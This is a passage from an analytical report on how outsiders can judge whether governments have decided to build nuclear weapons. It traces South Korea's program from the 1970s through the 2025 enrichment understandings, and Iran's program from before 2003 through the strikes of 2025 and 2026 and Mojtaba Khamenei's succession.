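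Park's treaty commitments were also misleading. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, four months after Park authorized the warhead team. Canadian diplomats told the Americans that he ratified it largely because Canada had made ratification a condition for selling him a reactor. Japan's ratification a year later was the closest thing in its record to a decision against the bomb, but Park's case shows that ratification alone is weak evidence of such a decision.

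### How the pressure worked

The Americans concentrated on the French plant. In the late summer of 1975 Ambassador Richard Sneider asked South Korean ministers to cancel it. The science minister called it a "learning tool", and the acting foreign minister insisted it was strictly for study and research. In October the South Korean ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to produce material for weapons. American officials replied that in a year of uninterrupted operation it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium, two and a half times the amount the IAEA assumed was needed for a first weapon. The ambassador conceded that this was "devastating".

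The Koreans had a better argument when they pointed to Japan, which was buying a much larger reprocessing plant from France without American objection. Sneider answered that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified border with North Korea. He was referring to how China, the Soviet Union and North Korea would react, which does not depend on what either government intended. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a 1975 memorandum to Kissinger, the White House aides Lodal and Elliott similarly warned that if South Korea began building the plant, others would widely assume it was seriously working on a weapon.

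Washington could press South Korea to cancel the French deal because Congress was treating cancellation as a condition for American loans for the country's next power reactors. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, supported the American position, and France would accept cancellation if its company was compensated. Park ended the negotiations with France in January 1976 and suspended Project 890 that December, after American officials had told his ministers directly that it threatened the alliance.

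The CIA thought that, besides pressure, the design team's poor results and the lack of any immediate need for a weapon made Park Chung Hee willing to suspend the work. Hayes and Moon give more weight to American reassurance, including a huge show of force in August 1976 after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border.

The Americans did all this without establishing what Park ultimately wanted. When a Korean official offered to open the plant to American inspectors, the diplomat Myron Kratzer replied that the basic concern was not the quality of the inspections but a "plutonium facility physically present" in South Korea. That objection would have applied whether or not the government had decided to build a bomb.

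### A bomb, an option or a bargaining tool

Foreign ministry files that Seoul opened in 2008 indicate that Park sought nuclear weapons until early 1976, as the journalist Yoon (2008) reported in *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons*. The CIA, however, had concluded in 1978 that Park decided in late 1974 only to acquire the capacity to build bombs, as a "precautionary measure carrying a tolerable level of risk". Hayes and Moon believe that Park first wanted a nuclear option to deter North Korea and later used the effort to influence American policy.

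There is some evidence for the CIA's view. Park's government had not considered who would control the finished weapons or how orders to use them would be sent, which it would have needed to do before fielding an arsenal. Park had also apparently told a Canadian minister that South Korea would need nuclear weapons if the United States withdrew its nuclear protection, which sounds like a condition for building them. The reported deadline of 1977 and the existence of the warhead team are evidence against the CIA's view, since a ruler with only a conditional plan could have told the designers to wait. But designing a weapon takes years, so a ruler who feared losing an ally might start the design early and still put off the decision to build.

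Park certainly decided to have a warhead designed, but it is less clear whether he also decided to produce it. If the report of his words to the journalists is accurate, South Korea was a hidden decider for about two years. If the CIA was right, South Korea was a hedger that went further than Japan ever did. The deadline slightly favors the first reading, though the evidence for it is a secondhand account of a remark. The CIA reached its more relaxed view after the program had failed. Either way, this period should not count as a clear example of an undecided hedger.

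The years after 1976 fit that description much better. In June 1978 the CIA found no evidence that South Korea was designing a weapon, stockpiling fissile material or trying to obtain a reprocessing plant. But the warhead designers had moved to research on conventional high explosives, which would also help if the program resumed. Missile work had restarted in September 1977, and South Korea had bought lasers that suggested a small uranium enrichment effort. Some leaders disliked this research, but the CIA thought they tolerated it because it preserved the option of building a bomb without committing the country to one.

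Much of the visible activity continued after the program was suspended. The clearest change was that the warhead team stopped work, which outsiders could not easily see. This supports the claim that undecided hedgers and hidden deciders look alike, although American intelligence did eventually learn a good deal about the team. Park's successor, General Chun Doo-hwan, scrapped the rest of the nuclear weapons and missile programs in the early 1980s, when he badly wanted recognition from the Reagan administration.

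### The experiments that came to light in 2004

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a state laboratory, had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. The method vaporizes uranium metal and uses lasers tuned to pick out uranium-235. Inspectors then examined other work South Korea had failed to report. The table gives the main results from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

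| Work | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–81 | A very small quantity of uranium at 0.72 percent uranium-235, barely above the natural level |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | A solution from irradiated fuel that contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium in all |
| Production of uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kilograms of natural uranium |
| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 200 milligrams, at an average of 10.2 percent and up to 77 percent |

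The 77 percent figure attracted the most attention. *South Korea made near bomb-grade uranium*, a Reuters report in Dawn, pointed out that it is not far below the level usual in bombs. But most of the uranium the scientists enriched was far below 77 percent, and by the IAEA's measure a first weapon would take 125,000 times as much as they enriched. The plutonium was about 98 percent plutonium-239, which is excellent for weapons, but any fuel that spends only a short time in a reactor yields such plutonium, and this fuel had spent 82 days there. A first weapon would have taken more than 11,000 times as much plutonium.

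South Korea's conduct looked worse than the quantities of material involved. It had reported the irradiated fuel to the IAEA as an unirradiated assembly it had discarded. Inspectors found particles containing plutonium in 1997, but South Korea did not acknowledge any separation when the agency raised the matter in 1999, and it did not admit the experiment until March 2004. It refused visits to the laser center in December 2002 and April 2003, and maintained that the enrichment research there used no nuclear material.

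### Who authorized the experiments

Seoul said that all the experiments had taken place "without the knowledge or authorization of the Government". It said that only KAERI's president had approved the laser work, which involved about 14 scientists and was part of a wider project on separating other elements. It also said that the scientists had done the plutonium experiment only to satisfy their curiosity. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* adds that KAERI did not tell its own ministry about the laser enrichment until June 2004, apparently because it thought it could conceal such small-scale work.

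The president of a state laboratory can authorize an experiment but cannot commit the country to building a bomb. If Seoul's account is true, the experiments were not a decision to build or even to hedge. They were still a breach by the state, because the government must report nuclear material whether or not its scientists tell it what they are doing.

The refusals of access are the main reason to doubt this account. The government turned the inspectors away, and it had less reason to do so if it didn't know what had happened in the laboratory. It may have relied on KAERI's assurances, or some officials may have known more than they admitted. The government's later actions are better evidence in its favor. It reported the laser enrichment about two months after learning of it, then gave inspectors access to the scientists, the sites and the dismantled equipment. A government protecting a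 weapons program would have been very unlikely to disclose its most incriminating experiment voluntarily.

The dates also fit better with scientists acting on their own than with a national plan. They separated the plutonium in 1982, after Chun had cut KAERI back. The enrichment came 18 years later, under a different president and an elected government. The CIA observed in 1978 that the strongest pressure to do more came "quite naturally from the nuclear research community". Skilled laboratory staff with a long-standing interest in lasers can continue a line of research long after the politicians who first wanted it have left office.

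The IAEA's Board of Governors called the failure to report a matter of "serious concern" but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the work had continued (IAEA, 2004). Critics thought this lenient. The Global Issues article *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) points out that Iran had carried out similar secret experiments, using 8 kilograms of uranium in its laser work compared with South Korea's 3.5, and faced an open-ended investigation. The board could have had good reasons to treat the two countries differently, but because the experiments were so alike, those reasons would have to come from what else it knew about each country.

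An analyst using a standard list of indicators would have found enrichment, plutonium separation, uranium metal, false reports and barred inspectors in South Korea. The most likely explanation, though, is that nobody with authority over nuclear policy had asked for the experiments. A government that tolerates such work without a plan is at least keeping an option open, but a government that doesn't know about the work may have no intention for the analyst to detect.

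### The debate since 2023

In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that if the North Korean threat grew, South Korea might bring in tactical nuclear weapons "or build them on our own", as quoted in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Republic of Korea*. The remark was closer to a conditional threat than to a plan, because the condition was vague and one of the two possible responses relied on American weapons. It also seems to have given South Korea leverage over the United States. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, President Joe Biden promised a new joint group to consult on nuclear planning and a visit by an American submarine that carries nuclear missiles. In return, Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

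The South Korean public supported nuclear weapons much more than the government did. A survey in early 2023 found that nearly 77 percent of South Koreans believed their country needed to develop its own nuclear weapons, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). Another poll found that 71 percent supported building a nuclear deterrent. These results show that the idea is respectable, but respondents may not have considered the sanctions or the damage to the alliance that might follow.

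Scholars once treated the subject as taboo. Cheong Seong-chang, who leads a group of researchers in favor of building the bomb, told The Korea Times (2025) that this changed in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and North Korea stepped up its nuclear program. Politicians became bolder too. In the 2024 contest to lead Yoon's party, Na Kyung-won called for nuclear weapons, while Han Dong-hoon wanted only the potential to make them, as Japan has. South Koreans usually call Han's position "nuclear latency", but this report calls it hedging.

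Yoon declared martial law in December 2024 and lost office in April 2025. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, does not call for nuclear weapons but has gained American support for much of what the advocates of latency wanted.

### The understandings of 2025

Japan already enriches uranium and reprocesses spent fuel with American consent, and South Korea has long wanted the same rights. Its 2015 nuclear agreement with Washington did not grant them, but it set up a commission to look for acceptable options and capped any future enrichment at 20 percent. On November 13, 2025, after President Donald Trump met Lee, the White House said it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing "for peaceful uses". It also backed South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines. Davenport (2025), in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*, notes that both technologies could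 also supply material for nuclear weapons, and that South Korea is actively debating the value of such weapons. North Korea's state news agency said the United States was helping the South become a "quasi-nuclear weapons state".

Lee's government says it wants to sell enriched fuel along with the reactors South Korea exports, and to reduce the spent fuel at its power stations. These commercial and environmental reasons are plausible for a country with a large nuclear industry, but a government that privately wanted the option to build nuclear weapons could give the same ones. In *South Korea’s Flirtation with Nuclear Latency*, Kim (2025) describes the shift in the American attitude as the main change, because South Korean opinion had already been growing more favorable while Washington still disapproved.

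The submarines add another ambiguity. In May 2026 the defense ministry published a plan for boats that run on low-enriched uranium, and promised to meet its non-proliferation obligations and agree on safeguards with the IAEA. Davenport (2026), in *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines*, took the plan to mean that South Korea would produce the fuel itself, and warned that the same technology could make weapons-grade uranium. Bahk (2026) reports in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* that by November the government was trying to get the fuel from the United States under a separate military agreement. The defense procurement agency had just approved the acquisition strategy, which aims to put the first boat in service in the late 2030s.

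Lee and Trump discussed the submarines, enrichment and reprocessing again in September, according to the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *Güney Kore ve ABD’den kritik görüşme* (2026). But the detailed security talks had effectively stalled after a first meeting in early June. In *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, Ji (2026) attributes this to delays in the $350 billion of investment South Korea promised in the same deal. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections may bring closer scrutiny from Congress. On November 19, South Korea's foreign ministry said the IAEA's first report on the submarine project had assessed the country's cooperation positively, as Jung (2026) reports in *IAEA gives positive assessment of S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project*.

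As of early December 2026, the United States supports South Korean enrichment and reprocessing in principle, but there is no agreed program for either. Lee's government has not announced that it wants the option to build nuclear weapons or that it has decided to build them.

### Open debate and hidden intent

South Korean newspapers already report who wants the bomb and why, so a spy could add little. Politicians are still arguing about whether the country should have it, which suggests that no decision has been made. Because they disagree, the next election is a better guide to what South Korea will do than the current president's private thoughts. Yoon raised the possibility of a South Korean bomb, but Lee, who had replaced him as president by the middle of 2025, does not. Even perfect knowledge of what Yoon thought in 2023 would have been out of date by then.

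Open debate does not rule out a hidden plan, however, and a government can use such debate for its own purposes. In May 1977, after President Jimmy Carter ordered plans to withdraw American nuclear weapons, officials and the South Korean press began to talk about acquiring a nuclear option. The CIA judged that Park's government had sanctioned the talk to reassure the public and to make Carter reconsider. The agency found no evidence that the government was actually debating whether to acquire nuclear weapons.

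Some American officials have apparently treated public demand for nuclear weapons as a warning sign. The Department of Energy put South Korea on its list of "sensitive" countries around the end of the Biden administration. The Washington Times (2025) reported a concern that Seoul might be secretly building strategic weapons, and its unnamed source attributed the listing to public statements by South Korean officials and the poll showing 71 percent support. If the source is right, the department inferred a possible secret program from public information. South Korea's foreign ministry instead attributed the listing to security problems involving the department's laboratories.

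South Korea's history gives little support for that inference. In 1975, ministers denied any interest in a bomb while the warhead team was at work. Two years later, when people were openly discussing a bomb, the CIA found no sign of new weapons research. These are only two episodes, but a government that has decided to build in secret has a reason to keep the subject out of the news.

Public demand for nuclear weapons is a more serious warning about what South Korea might do later. If the country lost its American guarantee, domestic consensus would become the deciding factor in Narang's theory. The polls suggest that much of that consensus already exists in South Korea, whereas a Japanese government would have to create it. But South Koreans elected Lee in 2025 despite this demand, so the polls are a poor guide to what the country will do while the alliance holds.

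The demand may also make the option harder to get. Eliot Kang, a former US assistant secretary of state, said in June 2026 that talks on nuclear cooperation become "complicated" when many South Koreans say their country must have nuclear weapons (Lee 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). He advised Seoul to be careful in its messages. A government that wants enrichment therefore has good reason to describe it as purely civil, whatever its members privately hope to gain, so that description is weak evidence of its intent.

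## What Iran's leaders decided about nuclear weapons

Iran came much closer to a bomb than Japan or South Korea, and American intelligence agencies have repeatedly published their view of whether its leaders have decided to build one. In 2025 and 2026 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and an Israeli strike killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iranian officials had warned, and American analysts believed, that attacks like these could lead Iran to build a weapon. Iran has therefore faced the events that analysts thought might force a decision. Japan and South Korea still have the United States as an ally, so nobody has seen what either would do without it.

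### The program before 2003

Iran's nuclear program began under the shah. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton 2013) recounts that in 1974 American analysts had "no doubt" that Iran would build weapons if the shah was still alive in the mid-1980s and other countries, particularly India, had gone ahead. Nobody had yet made that decision, and the shah, who would have made it, lost power in the 1979 revolution. The revolution's leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, suspended the program, but his government revived it in the mid-1980s during the war with Iraq, which was attacking Iran with missiles and chemical weapons.

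Iranian leaders have given different accounts of what they wanted at the time. Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards, told Khomeini in a letter near the end of the war that Iran could not win within five years without more resources, including the means to make "laser and nuclear weapons" in quantity. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (Zimmt 2026), a study for an Israeli security institute, quotes this letter and a 2015 interview with Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president. Rafsanjani said that the leadership had wanted an option in case its enemies turned to nuclear weapons. He said it had never dismissed the idea of using that option if some danger made it necessary, but had no plan to do so. His account closely fits the description of an undecided hedger, but he gave it a few months after Iran had agreed to a nuclear deal with six powers, when he had good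 reason to play down any stronger interest in weapons.

American agencies concluded in 2007, with high confidence, that Iranian military bodies had worked under government direction to develop nuclear weapons until the fall of 2003. The research the IAEA described in 2011 supports this conclusion. On this evidence, Iran before 2003 looks more like a hidden decider than an undecided hedger.

Ali Shamkhani, who became defence minister in the late 1990s, when the weapons work was under way, said on Iranian television in October 2025 that if he could go back to that time, he would support developing a bomb. The remark implies that Iran had not decided to build one. Either Shamkhani was keeping up the old denial, or he remembered the work as falling short of a commitment to build a bomb. Park Chung-hee's warhead team in South Korea raises the same difficulty, since a government can order design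 work before it has decided to build a weapon.

The order to stop is easier to establish. A dissident group exposed the plants at Natanz and Arak in August 2002, and American forces invaded neighboring Iraq the following March. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept stricter inspections. American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran halted its weapons work that fall, mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure. Henry Kissinger thought the invasion might have mattered more, and the two explanations are hard to separate. Either way, someone gave an order and others obeyed it, so there was a secret for spies to uncover. They took about four years to uncover it, and critics reasonably asked how long they would take to notice if the work resumed.

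### How a footnote shaped the American answer

In 2005 the agencies wrote that Iran "seeks nuclear weapons". That May they assessed with high confidence that Iran was "determined to develop nuclear weapons" despite its obligations and foreign pressure, though they did not consider Iran immovable. If the later estimate is right, Iran had stopped its weapons work more than a year earlier.

The draft of a new estimate, ready in June 2007, kept essentially the same conclusion. New intelligence then led the analysts to reexamine the old evidence and check whether Iran had planted the new material to deceive them. The final version was 140 pages long, with 1,500 source notes and an annex on other ways to interpret the new information. This was close to what Treverton wished the agencies had done before the invasion of Iraq.

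The estimate opened with the agencies' judgment that Iran had "halted its nuclear weapons program" in the fall of 2003. In the same sentence, they judged with slightly less confidence that Iran was at least "keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons". A few lines later, they said they did not know whether Iran currently intended to develop them.

A footnote to the first judgment defined a nuclear weapons program as work on weapon design and weaponization, and covert uranium conversion and enrichment. It excluded Iran's declared civil work on conversion and enrichment. Iran had resumed declared enrichment in January 2006 and made significant progress in installing centrifuges at Natanz in 2007. If the definition had included enrichment at Natanz, the agencies would have had to write that Iran had stopped one part of its program and was expanding another.

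The narrow definition made sense because hedgers and builders both need enrichment, but weapon design is much harder to explain as civilian work. A halt in design work is therefore better evidence of what a government has decided. But the definition left out enrichment, the slowest step. Treverton criticizes the published judgments for never explaining that the supply of fissile material would determine how soon Iran could have a bomb. Designing the weapon was a well-understood engineering task by comparison. A government that stops design work but continues enrichment may be hedging, or it may be building a bomb and doing the slowest step first.

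The footnote also classified enrichment by whether Iran had declared it. Natanz was secret until 2002, but once Iran had declared it, centrifuges there counted as civil work. The same machines in an undeclared plant would have counted toward a weapons program.

In one of the later judgments, the agencies wrote that they could not tell whether Iran would maintain the halt indefinitely "while it weighs its options", or whether it had set or would set "specific deadlines or criteria" for restarting. In the first case Iran would be an undecided hedger, and in the second it would have a conditional intention, or would form one later. But the agencies also wrote that only a political decision "to abandon a nuclear weapons objective" would plausibly keep Iran from eventually producing weapons. A government can abandon an objective only if it has one, so they assumed an intention that they had just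 said they could not confirm.

The agencies wrote the estimate for senior officials who knew the subject. President George W. Bush published its main judgments in December 2007, partly because he expected them to leak, and the first clause drew attention away from everything else. Iran's president called it a great victory, and the push for new sanctions weakened. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, later proposed showing such findings as a pie chart, with each slice sized by its importance. In his chart, weaponization would have had a significant slice, but a smaller one than enrichment.

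Later American statements repeated the main finding, but they did not all answer the same question.

| Date | Main wording | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Iran "seeks nuclear weapons" | A settled aim |
| November 2007 | Iran "halted its nuclear weapons program" in 2003 and is "keeping open the option" | A past order and a present option |
| January 2012 | "We do not know, however, if Iran will eventually decide to build nuclear weapons" | A future decision |
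| Until July 2024 | Iran is not doing the key work needed for a device it could test | Current work |
| October 2024 | Khamenei has not decided to resume the program | One man's decision |
| March 2025 | Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and Khamenei "has not reauthorized" the program | Current work and one man's order |

In 2012 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, treated whether Iran would decide to build nuclear weapons as a mystery that no spy could have settled. In October 2024 a spokesperson for the same office addressed whether Khamenei had already decided to build them, a question with a definite answer that the agencies could get wrong. The full sentence from March 2025, which The Intercept (2025) quotes, added that pressure on Khamenei to restart the program had probably grown. An agency can therefore be confident that a leader has not ordered a weapon built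 and still have little idea whether he will order one next year.

### The view that Iran had already decided

Albright and Brannan (2012), in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates and the Iranian Nuclear Program*, described a year of conversations between their research institute's staff and American and foreign officials. They found that the officials broadly agreed Iran had not decided to build weapons or to restart an organized weaponization program. Many, though not all, also believed that the regime had made a strategic decision many years earlier to obtain nuclear weapons. Few thought that this goal had ended in 2003.

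On this account, Iran halted the organized program in 2003 but kept the goal. It preserved its weapons expertise in various centers and universities, where specialists could continue to solve technical problems separately. It could also enlarge its enrichment program within the limits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the regime chose to build a weapon, it could quickly reassemble the specialists. An agency looking for a "restart" might miss all of this, because scattered research would never amount to one. Albright and Brannan feared that the American finding was falsely reassuring.

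European agencies had already reached different conclusions. In the mid-2000s German intelligence detected Iranian purchases related to weaponization and judged that the weaponization effort was probably continuing. It did not conclude that Iran had decided to build a weapon or restarted a program on the old scale. Britain and France judged that Iran had continued or restarted either its weaponization work or its broader efforts to build weapons. The Americans also had evidence of some weapons-related research after 2003 but did not consider it significant enough to change their view. Much of this disagreement was about how much research counts as a program.

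Albright and Brannan are right that "restart" was a poor test. Their evidence for an earlier strategic decision is weaker, since it consists of the opinions of unnamed officials. Most of those officials also thought Iran had not decided to build a bomb, so it is unclear what the earlier decision would have been. Iran's leaders may have decided to get a bomb and left open only the date, in which case Iran was a hidden decider waiting for a good moment. Or they may have decided only to acquire the means to build one. A well-placed source could in principle have said which, for instance by reporting whether Iranian officials still argued in private about having a bomb at all.

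Albright and Brannan wanted analysts to pay more attention to enrichment, stockpiles and the ability to build uninspected centrifuge plants as indicators of an ultimate decision to build weapons. These are easier to monitor than scattered research and are good evidence of how quickly Iran could act, but an undecided hedger would want them too.

### Khamenei's ruling and the threats to revise it

Khamenei ruled that Islam forbids nuclear weapons, and Iranian officials often cited the ruling when they denied wanting a bomb. If he meant it, Iran was not undecided in the years after 2003, because the one man who could authorize a weapon had decided against it. Many American officials believed his reluctance was genuine, according to a July 2026 New York Times report summarized in Israel National News' *US intelligence* (2026).

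But Zimmt finds that Khamenei never stopped believing that a threshold capability deterred Iran's enemies and helped ensure the regime's survival. He often pointed to Muammar Gaddafi, who dismantled Libya's nuclear program after 2003 and later fell to rebels who had Western help. A leader can forbid the bomb and still want the ability to make one. However, that ability deters enemies only if they think Iran might build a bomb, so Khamenei's strategy worked better if foreigners doubted his ruling.

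His officials began to encourage that doubt in 2024. In January Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said on television that nuclear weapons were not part of Iran's doctrine and that Iran had already achieved deterrence without them. A month later his predecessor, Ali Akbar Salehi, gave the interview in which he compared a weapon to a car. He said only that Iran had crossed all the thresholds of nuclear science and technology and had made some of the car's parts. Zimmt's summary is more definite, saying Salehi claimed that Iran had all the components of a nuclear weapon but had not yet assembled them. An analyst who read only the summary would think Salehi had nearly confessed.

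The threats became explicit that April, after Israel struck an Iranian consulate in Damascus and Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel. Slavin reports that General Ahmad Haq Talab, who was in charge of protecting Iran's nuclear sites, warned that Iran could "revise" its nuclear doctrine if Israel attacked them. In May Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said that Iran had "no decision to build a nuclear bomb" but would have to change its doctrine if its existence was threatened. According to Brewer in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability*, Iranian officials had often threatened to expand the nuclear program but had never before threatened to build weapons.

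Kharrazi's remark sounds like a conditional intention, but Iranian officials did not agree on the condition. One former official said it was an attack on Iranian soil, Haq Talab said it was an attack on the nuclear sites or even a threat to them, and others said it was a danger to the regime's existence. These differences fit better with officials improvising a deterrent than with a government deliberately keeping the details of a settled plan vague. Brewer also finds that officials made fewer such threats in the fall of 2024, when an Israeli attack had become more likely, and infers that they had come to think the threats invited one. In November, students asked Khamenei whether it was time to develop nuclear weapons. He replied that Iran would take all necessary actions to prepare itself against the United States, without endorsing a bomb or ruling one out.

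### Why Israel attacked in June 2025

Iranian scientists had meanwhile been getting closer to a weapon. Around March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence detected signs of computer modeling, explosives work and metals research that would all be useful for a bomb. American officials did not consider this a renewed weapons program or a sign of a decision to build a bomb. By July, though, American agencies had dropped their usual statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began exploring how to make a crude device, which would take less time than a missile warhead. In January 2025, the American agencies thought that public discussion of the bomb had encouraged its advocates inside the Iranian government.

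American intelligence thought Iran was up to three years from being able to produce a nuclear weapon and deliver it to a target (News-Press NOW, 2025), while Israel's Mossad thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* explains that the two estimates measured different things, since the American one included testing and a delivery system. Zimmt estimates that Iran needed under two weeks to enrich uranium to weapons grade and probably a few months to produce a first weapon.

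There was less disagreement about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Brewer finds that American and Israeli intelligence both thought Khamenei had not yet approved building one. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu often portrayed Iran as rushing to build a bomb, but when he defended the attack, he said building one could take Iran a year, or a few months.

Israel had several reasons to attack that did not depend on whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon. It worried about Iran's weaponization research and its plans to mass-produce ballistic missiles. In 2024 Israel had crippled Hezbollah, Iran's most capable ally, and destroyed Iran's best air defenses, which made an attack less dangerous. The Biden administration had urged Israel not to strike the nuclear sites, but President Donald Trump was willing to let it. Brewer observes that when a state is this close to a weapon,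 leaders may see its remaining ambiguity as "a distinction without a difference".

That is a serious argument for Israel, which might have had only weeks to detect an Iranian decision and respond. But it justifies an attack on the grounds of short warning, so it would apply equally to a threshold state whose leader had sincerely renounced the bomb. It doesn't support the claim that Iran was racing to build one.

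American leaders publicly confused whether Iran had decided to build a weapon with how close it was to having one. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told senators in March that Iran was not building a weapon. When reporters asked Trump about this in June, he said, "I don't care what she said", and insisted that the Iranians had been "very close to having it", according to Michigan Public (2025). Both could have been right, because Gabbard had described what Iran was doing and what Khamenei had authorized, while Trump described how near Iran was to a weapon.

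### What happened when the triggers came

During the June war, senior American intelligence officials said that Iran had still not decided to build a bomb, but could race for one if the United States struck the underground enrichment plant at Fordow or if Khamenei were assassinated, according to Iran International, which cited The New York Times. The United States bombed Fordow within days. Khamenei survived that war, but Israel killed him at the start of the next one, in February 2026. Most of the events that Iranian officials had named as possible triggers also took place.

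| Possible trigger | Who named it | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on Iranian soil | A former Iranian official | April and October 2024 |
| An attack on nuclear sites | Haq Talab | June 2025 |
| An American strike on Fordow | American intelligence officials | June 2025 |
| A threat to the regime's existence | Kharrazi | Arguably June 2025, and clearly February 2026 |
| The killing of Khamenei | American intelligence officials | February 2026 |

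After the strikes of June 2025, Iran still had some of the means to respond by building a weapon, though officials disagreed about the damage. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, Gabbard said Iran would need years to rebuild its main sites and the Pentagon put the setback at one to two years, but anonymous officials told CNN that the centrifuges were largely intact. Zimmt estimates that Iran still has about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, at least several hundred advanced centrifuges, and many of its specialists.

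Seven months after the strikes, there was little sign that Iran was rushing to build a weapon. In January 2026 Zimmt told a Persian-language radio station that construction continued at several Iranian sites but that he saw nothing connected to enrichment or weapons manufacturing. Shamay (2026), in *Nuclear countdown*, reported the remark under a headline about Iran racing for warheads. By August, Zimmt thought that Iran had in fact spent the months after the strikes trying to restore some enrichment capability at Fordow and at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site. That would have restored Iran's option to build a weapon, but it would not have been evidence that Iran had decided to build one.

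The second war did less damage to the nuclear program than the first. In May 2026 American intelligence estimated that Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon, the same as the previous summer, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. The United States had concentrated on Iran's leaders, conventional forces and arms industry. According to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, some analysts also thought that few major nuclear targets were left that could be safely destroyed.

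The New York Times reported in July 2026 that the agencies saw no move to restart enrichment or weapons development. Iran had taken steps to preserve what was left, and American officials said these included moving centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the report, the agencies believed the strikes might have set Iran back only six months if it had begun repairs and resumed enrichment immediately, which it evidently chose not to do.

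This is evidence against a settled plan to build a bomb if the nuclear sites were attacked, but it is not conclusive. Iran's leaders might have had such a plan and been afraid to carry it out. The June war had shown how thoroughly foreign intelligence had penetrated the program, and visible repairs might have prompted more bombing. They might also have begun the work in secret.

Some invented numbers show how much this evidence should count. Suppose an analyst thought before June 2025 that there was a 30 percent chance of such a plan. If there was a plan, the chance that the agencies would still see no restart 13 months later was perhaps 40 percent, because of the damage, the danger and the possibility of concealment. If there was no plan, the chance was 90 percent. The analyst should then lower the probability of a plan to 16 percent. If fear and concealment raise the 40 percent figure to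 80 percent, the probability of a plan falls only to 28 percent, and the lack of an observed restart is almost no evidence either way.

The outcome is consistent with what the American officials had said, which was only that Iran *could* race for a bomb. It also shows that events that look certain to force a decision may not force one. Some Iranians responded to the new danger by looking for other protection, as Japan's officials had when North Korea was working toward a bomb. During the 2026 war Iran took control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Rezaei, who had asked Khomeini for nuclear weapons in the 1980s, now said that the strait was worth more than "dozens of atomic bombs".

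### A new leader and an open argument

Fortune (2026) reported that before the 2026 war, the US National Intelligence Council had concluded that neither limited strikes nor a long campaign was likely to bring a new government to power, even if they killed the current leaders. That proved correct, and by March Khamenei's son Mojtaba had succeeded him. The New York Times reported in July that American agencies considered the son far more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father had been. They also thought the father's killing had strengthened Iran's nuclear ambitions.

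The Jerusalem Post's summary gives some reasons for caution. The evidence came from public statements and conversations the agencies had intercepted, and much of it dated from before the war, when Mojtaba Khamenei was not in charge. He has been in hiding since the strike that killed his father and injured him, and has had limited contact with other officials. The agencies may well be right that he wants the bomb, but his wish becomes a decision to build one only when he gives an order that subordinates can act on, and in July the agencies had seen no sign of such an order. Officials also said he favored a thermonuclear warhead for a long-range missile, which would take much longer to develop than the crude device Iranian scientists had been exploring.

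If Ali Khamenei's ruling was sincere, his death may have moved Iran from having decided against the bomb to being undecided, without any change at its nuclear sites. His death also made earlier intelligence about the leader's intentions much less useful. By 2025 American agencies had centered their public judgments on what Khamenei had authorized, which was of little help in predicting what his successor would do.

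Iranians have argued about the bomb much more openly since the attacks. In October 2024, 39 members of parliament had called for a change of defense doctrine. In September 2025, 71 members asked for nuclear weapons outright. Two months later Mohammad-Reza Naqdi, a senior adviser to the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, published an article arguing that nuclear weapons were a poor deterrent. He listed ten cases in which an enemy had attacked a nuclear-armed state. Other skeptics have practical objections. Ariabarzan Mohammadi, a professor at the University of Tehran, thinks that deterrence would require at least thirty bombs and test explosions of ten of them.

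Zimmt allows that some officials who oppose a bomb may be covering for a secret effort to build one, but thinks that at least part of the public argument over whether Iran should have the bomb is genuine and that the leaders probably disagree among themselves. If their private discussions are similar to the public argument, Iran has not decided. The public argument is weaker evidence than it would be in South Korea, because Iranian editors and officials know what the regime will tolerate, and the regime gains some deterrence by letting the bomb's advocates speak.

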